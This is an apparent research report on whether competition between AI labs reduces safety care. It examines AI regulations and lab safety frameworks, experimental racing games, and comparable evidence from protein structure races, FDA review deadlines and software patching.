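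Companies generally have to involve outside evaluators, and the Code's standard of at least 20 business days for most tests applies to them as well as to the company's own testers. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Companies publish just summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details.

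California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of making a material change to it, publish the new version with a justification. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

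| Law | Main start date | Who sees the safety documents | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | The public, with redactions | Usually 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | The public, with redactions | 72 hours |

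SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used to train any earlier model it builds on. According to Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so the law may not require a report for many of them. If Anthropic publishes system cards for those models, it does so for some reason other than SB 53.

None of these laws can easily explain the short tests of GPT-4o and o3, because both tests came before the first EU duties took effect. The laws are a stronger rival explanation for changes since mid-2025, especially in what labs write down.

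### Which way the law pushes each sign of caution

A law can change a caution proxy even if no lab has become more or less worried about its rivals. The effect depends on the proxy:

| Caution proxy | Likely effect of the law | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing | Up for short tests, possibly down for long ones | Twenty business days becomes the normal period |
| Outside evaluators' access | Up, but partly out of sight | The Code calls for outside tests, and their results go to the AI Office |
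| Delay between finishing and releasing | Up | The company needs an approved framework and a report first |
| Staged access | Up | The Code lists gradual release as a way to reduce risk |
| System card | Up in California, partly out of sight in the EU | SB 53 requires publication, while the EU receives the full report privately |
| Commitments in a safety framework | Up for weak frameworks, down for ambitious ones | Companies move towards the legal minimum |

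The Code's standard for testing time has so far had little visible effect on how long outside evaluators get. For both Claude releases that Charnock and colleagues examined, from May and September 2025, evaluators had a week, even though the Act's duties began between the two. But the Commission could not yet enforce those duties, and the Code gives 20 days only as an example. Comparing models released before and after August 2026 in the same way would be a fairer test.

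Microsoft is a clear case of law weakening a commitment. In its first framework, the company promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The Code requires a review of the framework every twelve months. Zhu correctly counts the change as a weakening, but the company's explanation has nothing to do with rivals.

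xAI may be another case. Its framework from December 2025 said that a model should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. The June 2026 version replaced this with general language about deciding whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The new sentence follows the Code's wording almost exactly. It could come from a lawyer copying the Code, from a wish to escape a number, or from both.

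The law could also affect how often labs release models. Under the Code, a company can skip outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model generally has to score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, though the company can disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This gives labs a legal reason to prefer several small releases to one large one.

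The Code limits this practice. The earlier model must have been through a full risk assessment, unless it came out before the Code did. A lab can't compare each small update with the last one and never do a full assessment again.

A rule can narrow the gap between labs. Suppose the leader's new model needs a full assessment that delays it by a month, while its follower's next model qualifies for the lighter treatment. The leader then loses about a month of its lead. Because the rule has made the leader more cautious and the competition closer, the data would show more caution when competition is closer. That could hide a real tendency for close competition to make labs less careful.

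OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code, so the law can't easily explain differences between them. It could explain why all three change at about the same time, which a researcher might otherwise take for labs copying each other. Comparing them with companies that did not sign could help distinguish the law's effect from copying.

### Promises that move to another document

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy says the company will deal with legal requirements in separate documents. One of these is its Frontier Compliance Framework, whose first version appeared on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect.

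The earlier policy, version 2.2, committed Anthropic to planning independent checks of its security, including testing a sample of its security controls and hiring well-known experts to try to break in. Version 3.0 dropped the passage. But the July 2026 edition of the compliance framework says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has independent reviewers examine them. Anthropic didn't mention any connection between the two documents in its published explanation of version 3.0.

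Zhu first coded Anthropic's commitment to outside security checks as removed, but reclassified it as moved after three repeat codings all found its counterpart in another document. Someone who compared only the two versions of the policy would conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the checks. The new text is less specific than the old, but it may be easier to enforce because SB 53 lets California fine large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. The same change could therefore look like less care, the same care or more care, depending on which document a researcher reads and whether specific wording or legal force matters more.

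The date of the move is also uncertain, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the website that hosts it. The framework's changelog describes them briefly, but outsiders cannot check its descriptions against the texts. The framework might already have contained the passage on security checks when the policy dropped its own version in February 2026, or Anthropic might have added it months later.

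Moves like this explain very little of the weakening that Zhu found. Only eight of the 306 changes were moves, and the share stays at 75% without them. But Zhu could identify a move only if the promise reappeared in another public document. If a company moved a promise into a confidential report to the AI Office, the change would look like a removal.

Legal penalties also give companies a reason to separate their binding promises from their voluntary ones. Breaking an ambitious voluntary promise hurts a company's reputation, but if the same promise is in a framework that a state can enforce, breaking it can also lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer would put the minimum in the legal document and leave the ambitions in the voluntary one, in softer language. Version 3.0 describes the goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". A reader could mistake such changes in wording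 for a loss of care when the lab's testing has not changed.

### Releasing a model before a deadline

A new law can also change release dates. If its duties apply only to models released after a certain date, a lab with a model almost ready can avoid them by releasing it sooner. Releases then bunch just before the deadline and thin out just after it, as has happened with drug approvals.

Suppose that complying with the law would cost a lab K, and that bringing a release forward by t days costs at², because each further day is harder to save than the last. The lab hurries if at² is less than K, or

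t < √(K/a).

If K is $2 million and a is $5,000, labs will bring forward any release planned for the first 20 days after the deadline. For example, six labs might each plan one release, at 25, 15 and 5 days before the deadline and 5, 15 and 25 days after it. The releases planned for 5 and 15 days after the deadline will move to the last day before it, so five releases will come before the deadline and one after.

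If each lab had planned 30 days of testing and the two that hurry save time by testing less, those two test for about 25 and 15 days. The deadline causes both the shorter tests and the close release dates. But an outsider who sees several rivals release models almost together, two of them after unusually short tests, might blame competition.

The first EU deadline doesn't seem to have had this effect on OpenAI. A model released before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify. If it had cared much about the extra two years, it could probably have launched a week earlier. It had agreed to sign the Code, and enforcement was still a year away, so complying may not have been much of a burden.

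SB 53 probably doesn't explain why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 within about three weeks in November and December 2025, just before the law took effect. All three companies already published system cards, so they had little to gain by avoiding a duty to publish. OpenAI and Google had also released important models in December 2024, when no such deadline was near.

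The other EU dates should have different effects. A lab gained little by releasing a model just before enforcement began in August 2026, because the Commission's powers also cover models released during the previous year. The August 2027 date applies to old models, so it is more likely to cause a wave of withdrawals than of launches.

The Code also creates smaller, recurring deadlines. A company can skip the six-monthly update to its report on a leading model if it will release a more capable one within a month. A lab whose update is nearly due therefore has a slight reason to finish its next model sooner. If several labs released models at about the same time, their updates would fall due together, and their next releases might cluster again.

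Safety documents follow the legal calendar more closely than model releases do. xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and again on 30 June 2026, about a month before EU enforcement began. Anthropic published its latest compliance framework nine days before EU enforcement began. With so many documents and several legal dates, some would fall close together by chance. Still, SB 53 would explain why xAI revised its framework in the last days of December, and the race claim would not.

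## Laboratory experiments on racing and unsafe choices

Laws, budgets and release schedules change while AI labs compete. In an experiment, researchers can hold these constant and see how people behave when they have a rival. In the experiment closest to the AI race, Fernández Domingos and Han paid people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology.

### A two-player race

The software paired players at random. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

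Winners, but not losers, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round onwards.

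Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured by a separate choice among six bets, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices | Expected payoff if both always play Safe | Expected payoff if both always play Unsafe |
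|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, the expected payoff for two reckless players fell by three quarters, but players behaved almost exactly as before.

Players chose Unsafe more often at the 10% level, which the researchers added after seeing the first results. But the researchers tested the three levels one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and they do not report randomly assigning players to levels. South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% level, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The difference may therefore partly reflect who signed up and when.

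The researchers also modelled a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When this tendency is strong, players almost never choose Unsafe once the maximum risk is 90%. The model matched what people did only when the tendency was weak.

### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.64 in one full version of the regression and 0.61 in the other, which means that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time does so about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe choice. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.28 (p = 0.057), equivalent to a rise from 50% to 57%.

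The evidence on race position is weaker. In the full regression that takes account of each player's first choice, being a step further ahead lowered the log odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without that control, the figure was 0.238 (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when the two players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the first version gives the association in all four situations:

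| Choices in the previous round | Change in log odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

Players who were ahead were clearly less likely to choose Unsafe only when both sides had just played Safe. When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, they chose it again more often the further ahead they were. A simpler regression that averages over the four situations also has a small positive coefficient on the player's lead, but it is not significant at the 5% level. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a much stronger claim than these results support.

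### How Unsafe play creates the lead

No one assigned players their positions in the race. Every player started level, and the lead at any later point was

0.5 × (own Unsafe choices − rival's Unsafe choices).

Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. The scoring rule guaranteed this in every race that didn't end in a tie, so the finding provides no evidence about how being ahead affects people.

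The same rule distorts the comparison between players who are ahead and players who are behind. Suppose a bold player chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and a cautious one 40% of the time, regardless of the score. After four rounds, the bold player leads by 0.8 steps on average. An observer would see leaders choosing Unsafe twice as often as followers and might conclude that leading makes people reckless. Now suppose that being ahead lowers the bold player's rate to 70% and being behind raises the cautious player's to 50%. The leader still chooses Unsafe more often, so the comparison hides the fact that being behind makes the cautious player take more risks. The same two-way causation biases estimates for real labs.

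Including a player's first choice in the regression removes some of this distortion, because bold players are more likely to start with Unsafe. When the researchers included it, the estimated effect of being ahead became more negative, as expected if boldness had been masking a reaction to the score. But a single choice is a poor measure of how bold someone is, and the researchers warn against reading the coefficients as causal.

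A cleaner comparison in the existing data would be between players' second-round choices after the rival opened with Safe and after the rival opened with Unsafe. The pairing was random and neither player had yet seen the other act, so the rival's first choice was as good as random from the player's point of view. The comparison would therefore show whether the rival's opening changed the player's behaviour, but not why. A player who opens with Safe against an Unsafe rival is always exactly half a step behind, so copying the rival and trying to catch up would look the same.

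### Assigning the starting gap at random

To measure the effect of position, experimenters could give one player in each pair a head start. They would toss a coin to decide who gets it and draw its size at random, say half a step, 1.5 steps or three steps, with some pairs starting level. Both players would know the gap. Because the gap exists before anyone makes a choice, it can't be the result of one player being bolder, so any systematic difference in first-round choices must come from the gap.

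In later rounds, the players' own choices would change the gap, so the experimenters could still compare players by the head start they drew, but not by their current lead.

This design would also test closeness separately from rank. If the race claim is right, a leader half a step ahead should choose Unsafe more often than a leader three steps ahead, because a half-step lead can vanish in one round, whereas a rival needs at least six rounds to make up three steps. Existing results mostly concern whether a player is ahead or behind, not by how much.

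One more change would separate the effect of the gap from the urge to copy. The experimenters could have players race a computer, tell them it is a computer, and draw its choices at random. Whenever the computer chose Unsafe, they would take back the extra half step, so the player would see an unsafe rival without falling behind.

Such an experiment would be cheap. It would need about 385 people in each of the two groups compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if 50% of one group and 60% of the other chose Unsafe in the first round. Paying each person £7, the most that Fernández Domingos and Han offered, would cost less than £5,500.

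In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) had 86 people in Zurich play the role of firms, in pairs, that could pay for a chance to move their technology up a step. Pairs were randomly assigned to start level or one step apart. The firm in front earned 200 points a round and the one behind earned nothing. Firms that were level earned 100 points each in the version without competition and nothing in the one with full competition.

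In an experiment by Aghion and colleagues, full competition raised investment by level firms by about 35% when the game was likely to last and by 28% when it was likely to end soon, but lowered investment by firms that were behind. These results use only first-round decisions, because the players' positions were no longer random after that. The players had no safety choice to make, so the experiment can't show whether competition would have made level firms less careful about safety.

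### Taking the rival away

Everyone in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people are less careful in a race than outside one. Testing that would require some participants to work alone.

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, made that comparison with 260 students in Arizona. For each grid of 25 covered tiles, the students guessed whether most were yellow or blue. Before guessing, they could uncover tiles at a rate of one per second. A correct guess earned a point worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point. Students in the competitive version got nothing for a grid if a rival had already guessed it correctly.

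Students with a rival uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their guesses were about 7 percentage points less likely to be correct. They guessed on less evidence even though a wrong answer lost them as much as a correct one earned.

The experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's explanation that its tests got shorter because they became more efficient. Half of the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster, without collecting less evidence. Under competition, they uncovered about 3.1 fewer tiles but didn't get measurably faster. Tiokhin and Derex note that people worked harder under competition in other experiments, and they suspect that guessing early was easier here. A lab that can buy more processors has an easier way to speed up than these students had.

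Reverse causality is not a problem in this experiment, because each rival was a recording of an earlier student who had played alone, and players could not affect its speed. However, assignment was not fully random, since students got a rival if an unused recording was available and otherwise played alone. Those playing alone had a fixed 20 minutes, while those with a rival played until they had finished the rival's set of grids. Students with a rival could therefore finish sooner by guessing quickly, and some may have hurried because they wanted to leave.

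In this game, a careless rival can make being careful a better strategy. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player whose rival guesses after uncovering very few tiles does best by uncovering many, because the rival will often be wrong and a wrong guess leaves the point available. Against a careful rival, the best response is to guess at the same time or slightly earlier. Similarly, a hasty competitor may be less likely to make a lab hurry if customers punish a faulty release than if they have already signed contracts by the time the faults appear.

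### Role-play with people who know the field

Students and online workers may not behave like AI executives. Simulation exercises use better-informed players but give up almost all experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies. At least 39 sessions included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

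Companies in the game usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Those racing for the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. The facilitator offered the team about to deploy such a system the option of waiting in almost every session, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

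Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and OpenAI delayed Astra, but none of the teams in the game held back a model. The companies' models were far less powerful than the ones at the end of the game, so the decisions aren't strictly comparable. A real company also has to deal with customers, staff and regulators after its decision, whereas the game ends after the last turn, and a team that waits on that turn may lose.

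Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Every session had competing teams, so there are no sessions with a single developer to compare the races with. The evidence is the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Their account is useful for finding tactics that a simple model would leave out, such as asking a government to pay for safety, but it can't show that competition caused the neglect.

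### Why the size of the effect doesn't carry over

Tiokhin and Derex's result makes one part of the race argument credible, namely that people who can lose a reward to a faster rival will settle for less evidence, even when errors are penalized. But we can't convert 3.7 tiles into days of safety testing. The participants also decided alone and for small sums, while a release decision at a lab involves safety staff, lawyers and executives over weeks or months. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt millions of people who had no say in the release.

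The rewards that experimenters choose matter even more. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, if a rival plays Safe for nine rounds, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and, with a maximum risk of 60%, can expect about 103 units, or 75% more. In Gan's model of three AI labs, arriving a month earlier in a tie is worth 2.5%, which might be too little to motivate people who would hurry for 75%.

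Experimenters could vary, between those two figures, the reward for a narrow win to find the point at which players stop taking risks for it. Applying the result to AI labs would still require an estimate from real markets of what a short head start is worth to them.

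## Competition, deadlines and quality in other fields

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they compete for a reward that no experimenter set, since the team that publishes a shape first gets more credit than the team that comes second. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 25 years of results to find out whether these races make the science worse. Their study and studies of AI labs face the same problem, because whatever attracts rivals to a project may also make it harder to do well.

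### How a possible rival shortens the work

To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of it, exposes them to X-rays and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. More time at any stage can improve the result. In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither knows how far the other has got.

A scientist with no rival stops when another month of work would improve the result by no more than r, the monthly rate at which she discounts the future. Hill and Stein show that a possible rival raises this threshold to

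r + g(w − l) / (Δ(2w − g(w − l))).

Here g is the probability that a rival is working on the protein, w and l are the winner's and loser's shares of the project's value, and Δ is the longest possible gap between the two start dates.

Suppose the scientist certainly has a rival, the winner gets 60% of the value and the loser 40%, and they start up to eight months apart. The race then adds 2.5 percentage points to the threshold, so she stops while another month would still improve her result noticeably. If they start at most four months apart, the race adds 5 points. If the winner and loser each get half the value, it adds nothing, however close the rival is.

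The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, let Hill and Stein test the model. They studied 20,434 proteins that no one had solved before, of which 16,215 came from ordinary university and company laboratories. They measured four things:

- **Potential.** They predicted how often other scientists would cite the result, using only facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein.
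- **Competition.** They counted a race if a second team had already submitted its own version when the first team's became public.
- **Time.** They counted from the X-ray session to the submission, which leaves out the growing of the crystals.
- **Quality.** They combined three technical scores for how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them.

The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so a team can't inflate its own. In 2014 it ran the same checks on all its older structures, so a structure from 1995 is scored the same way as one from 2015.

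Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins at the 10th, an increase of about 60%. Scientists finished the structures of the high-potential proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a typical structure down to about the bottom quarter.

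### Hard proteins or hurried scientists

Important proteins may be harder to solve, and a harder protein would yield a worse structure even without competition, so difficulty could be a confounder. Hill and Stein tested this in several ways. The table converts their estimates to common units.

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary laboratories | 2.4 months shorter | 0.67 standard deviations lower |
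| The same, adjusted for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.61 lower |
| The same, within one scientist's projects, without the size adjustment | 1.5 months shorter, but possibly zero | 0.49 lower |
| Ordinary laboratories, minus the same difference in groups that care less about being first | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 lower |
| Human proteins against others, adjusted for size | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

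Protein size predicts quality well, because larger proteins are harder to crystallise and to model. Adding size to the regression tripled the share of the variation in quality it explained, from 7% to 21%, but reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about a tenth. Comparing projects by the same scientist makes it unlikely that the effect arises because careless scientists choose the most important proteins.

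The most convincing comparison is between structural-genomics groups and other laboratories. These groups are publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories, so they lose less if someone else finishes first. Difficult proteins are still difficult for them, so if difficulty fully explained why quality falls as potential rises, the fall would be as steep in their work as in other laboratories'. It was less than half as steep. At the lowest levels of potential, the two kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality.

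Quality also fell with potential in the consortia, by about 0.26 standard deviations over the same range. Subtracting this decline leaves an effect of competition of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is correct if important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. But if quality fell because the consortia also care a little about being first, the subtraction removes part of the effect, and the true figure is closer to 0.65. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 and call it a conservative lower bound. Their method assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both groups, though the consortia deliberately chose less-studied proteins.

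The consortia also show why working time is a poor measure of care. They took about 0.6 years per structure, compared with 1.7 for other laboratories, largely because they often submitted a structure without writing a paper about it. Their structures were still better on average, partly because they were simpler.

### The rival that scientists expect

Hill and Stein also directly compared proteins that were in a recorded race with proteins that weren't. Scientists finished the proteins in a race about five months sooner, but Hill and Stein detected no difference in quality.

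Their explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, while the archive records only rivals who turned out to exist. In their survey, structural biologists thought even a modest project had a 57% chance of a competitor, but only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories ended up in a recorded race. Measuring competition by the gap between AI labs' released models has the same weakness, because managers may also react to models that rivals have not released.

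To get around this, Hill and Stein used an instrument, meaning an outside factor that shifts competition and can affect quality only through it. Their instrument was whether a protein was human, since possible medical uses attract more teams. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely than other proteins to be in a race and were, if anything, slightly simpler.

This is the least convincing of their tests. Taken literally, its estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, or by nearly 16 when Hill and Stein used scientific potential as the instrument instead. They warn that nobody observes such an extreme change and that the true relationship may not be a straight line. The large figures may also mean that recorded races capture only a little of the competition scientists feel, or that the instruments affect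 quality in some other way.

Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project. They told some, chosen at random, that the chance of a competing team was below 10%, and others that it was above 90%. Of just over 3,000 scientists contacted, 309 completed the survey. Those told that a rival was likely said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17.

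The scientists' planned quality checks fell much less than their planned time. They said which of six precautions they would take, such as repeating a key experiment or reviewing the computer code, and a probable rival lowered their average score by only 3.4%. Plans to repeat the main experiment and run additional ones fell by 5% to 10%. So they thought they could save a third of the time and keep nearly all the checks. They may have been right, or reluctant to admit that they would skip some. Judging by the archive's quality scores, haste does more damage than a list of completed checks would show.

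Hill and Stein also surveyed thousands of researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics. When a rival was likely, researchers in every field planned shorter projects, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks on average.

An AI version of the archive study would have far fewer cases, since the leading labs have released dozens of major models rather than thousands. It would also need a quality score that someone other than the lab calculates the same way for every model. Researchers could create one by running a fixed set of attacks on old and new models, though labs withdraw many old models. AI developers with no incentive to race might serve as a counterpart to the consortia.

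The survey would be much easier to copy. Researchers could describe a new model to managers and safety staff, tell a random half of them that a rival will probably release a similar model within a month, and ask everyone to plan the new model's tests. The answers would show what people expect to do, which could differ from what they do under pressure, but the random assignment would rule out reverse causality.

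### Haste without a rival

Drug regulators can also be hasty, although they have no competitor in their own country. In 1992, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. At first, the agency had six months for drugs that offered an important advance and 12 months for the rest. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees from drug companies.

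In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after it changed to ten. That the peak moved with the deadline strongly suggests that the deadline caused it.

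Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later receiving a new warning of the most serious kind were 3.3 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, but this figure is imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Manufacturers were also somewhat more likely to discontinue some forms of these drugs, but that difference could have been due to chance.

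The regressions adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Even so, reviewers may have approved the easy drugs early and left the doubtful ones until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also compared the drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and found a similar difference.

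Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published an earlier version of the finding in 2008, and FDA officials disputed it. The later study covers a longer period and uses windows other than two months. It includes only approved drugs, so it can't show whether deadlines also led the FDA to reject good ones.

A deadline can affect work even when it isn't official. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li examined drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. As far as the researchers know, no country formally judges its regulators on their output for the calendar year.

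Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li looked for other explanations, but found that the December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and that the American companies for which they had dates hadn't timed their applications to get a December decision. The rush was greater in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December, and the drugs approved in those rushes had even more adverse effects.

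Cohen, Gurun and Li estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Their data do not include the people whom the drugs helped, so they add that faster approval might still benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious. Similarly, a study that counted only the harms after an AI model's release could not show whether the lab had tested too little.

Deadlines can therefore make careful organisations rush even when nobody is trying to overtake them. Staff who tested GPT-4o described this kind of pressure when they complained about a launch date. A conference, the end of the year or a legal deadline could make several labs hurry at once, which would look like a race.

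Carpenter and colleagues could learn from the FDA's deadlines because Congress set the dates without knowing which drugs would be ready. Legislators similarly set the start dates of AI laws without knowing which models would be ready. A company's launch date is useful only if managers fixed it before they knew what their rivals would do. A launch tied to an annual conference scheduled a year ahead would qualify. If managers brought a launch forward after hearing about a rival's model, the deadline would be part of competition's effect.

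### Competition that speeds up repairs

In software, competition seems to make companies fix security flaws faster. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches when few or many other vendors had the same flaw. They could do this because a flaw often affects several vendors' products, and the number of vendors varies from flaw to flaw.

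In one study of software patching, competition from vendors in the same market affected how quickly companies patched a flaw, but so did the presence of vendors in other markets that shared it. The second finding suggests that companies have reasons to hurry besides rivalry for customers. Once one company patches a flaw, attackers can study the patch and use what they learn against every other company that still has the flaw, including those in other markets.

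Much the same test could be run on AI labs, because some jailbreaks work on several labs' models. A researcher who discovered one could report it to every affected lab on the same day and record how long each took to block it. With enough jailbreaks, the researcher could compare how long a lab took when its closest rival was also affected with how long it took when that rival was not.

But a vendor that repairs flaws quickly may still release products carelessly. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a theoretical model in which competition can lead to both. The vendor with the more valuable product releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and then invests more in patching. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers receive it, so fixing flaws after release costs less per customer in a larger market.

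The same economics apply to a chatbot that runs on the lab's own computers, where one change to its safeguards protects every user at once, but not to a downloaded model, because the lab can't take back the old copies. Repairs also can't undo harm that has already happened. In structural biology, later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost to haste, but an improved version took 3.1 years on average, and teams usually had to start again from new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

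Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browser patches from 2009 to 2018. Unlike Arora, Forman and colleagues, Jo found that browser makers fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, which usually means fewer competitors or less equal ones. The benefit weakened when one company became too dominant.

Browsers suit such a study because people pay nothing for them, so companies can't compete on price, and because public records show when someone discovered a flaw and when the maker fixed it. But market concentration is the same for all browsers at any given time, so Jo is comparing different periods, and patching may have sped up for other reasons, such as better tools for finding and fixing bugs. A study of AI labs that used the size of the lead as its only measure of competition would have the same problem.

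### When competition rewards care

An earlier version of the study, Jo (2017), includes a model that helps explain why competition can have opposite effects. Each of n companies chooses how much to invest in security. Some users are loyal to one browser whatever happens, and the companies share the rest in proportion to their security. If B is the share of loyal users, a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of security, each company chooses a security level of

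√((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ).

A monopolist invests nothing in security, because doing so would gain it no users. With no loyal users and a/φ equal to 1, security is 0.50 with two companies, 0.47 with three and 0.43 with four. Two competitors is the best number, and each additional one makes the others slightly less careful.

The term (n − 1)/n² also appears in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, where it measures the benefit of being slightly less careful. Competitors in that model win by loosening their restrictions, so competitive pressure makes them less careful. In Jo's model, the same pressure makes competitors more careful because they win by improving their security.

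Competition can reward security only if customers can recognise it. Jo suggests that some users are loyal because they don't know how secure the browsers are. In Jo's model, if three quarters of users can't tell how secure a browser is and stay with the one they have, every company's security level falls by half. If no users can tell, it falls to zero, however many companies there are.

Hill and Stein found that scientists hurried to be first even though anyone can look up a protein structure's quality scores in the archive. Making quality visible therefore isn't always enough to prevent rushing. For competition to encourage care, the reward for quality has to be larger than the reward for speed.

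A simple formula puts the two rewards together. Suppose another week of testing would make a model better and win the lab q percentage points of the market if customers noticed the whole improvement. They notice only a fraction v of it, and the week's delay costs the lab h points. Let k measure how readily customers switch between labs, which should rise as the labs' models become more alike. Competition then changes the lab's gain from the extra week by

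k(vq − h).

If q is 5 and h is 2, competition encourages more testing when customers notice more than 40% of the improvement, and less when they notice under 40%. A higher k strengthens the incentive in either case. Close competition could therefore make one lab more careful and another less careful, or lead the same lab to do more of some tests and less of others.

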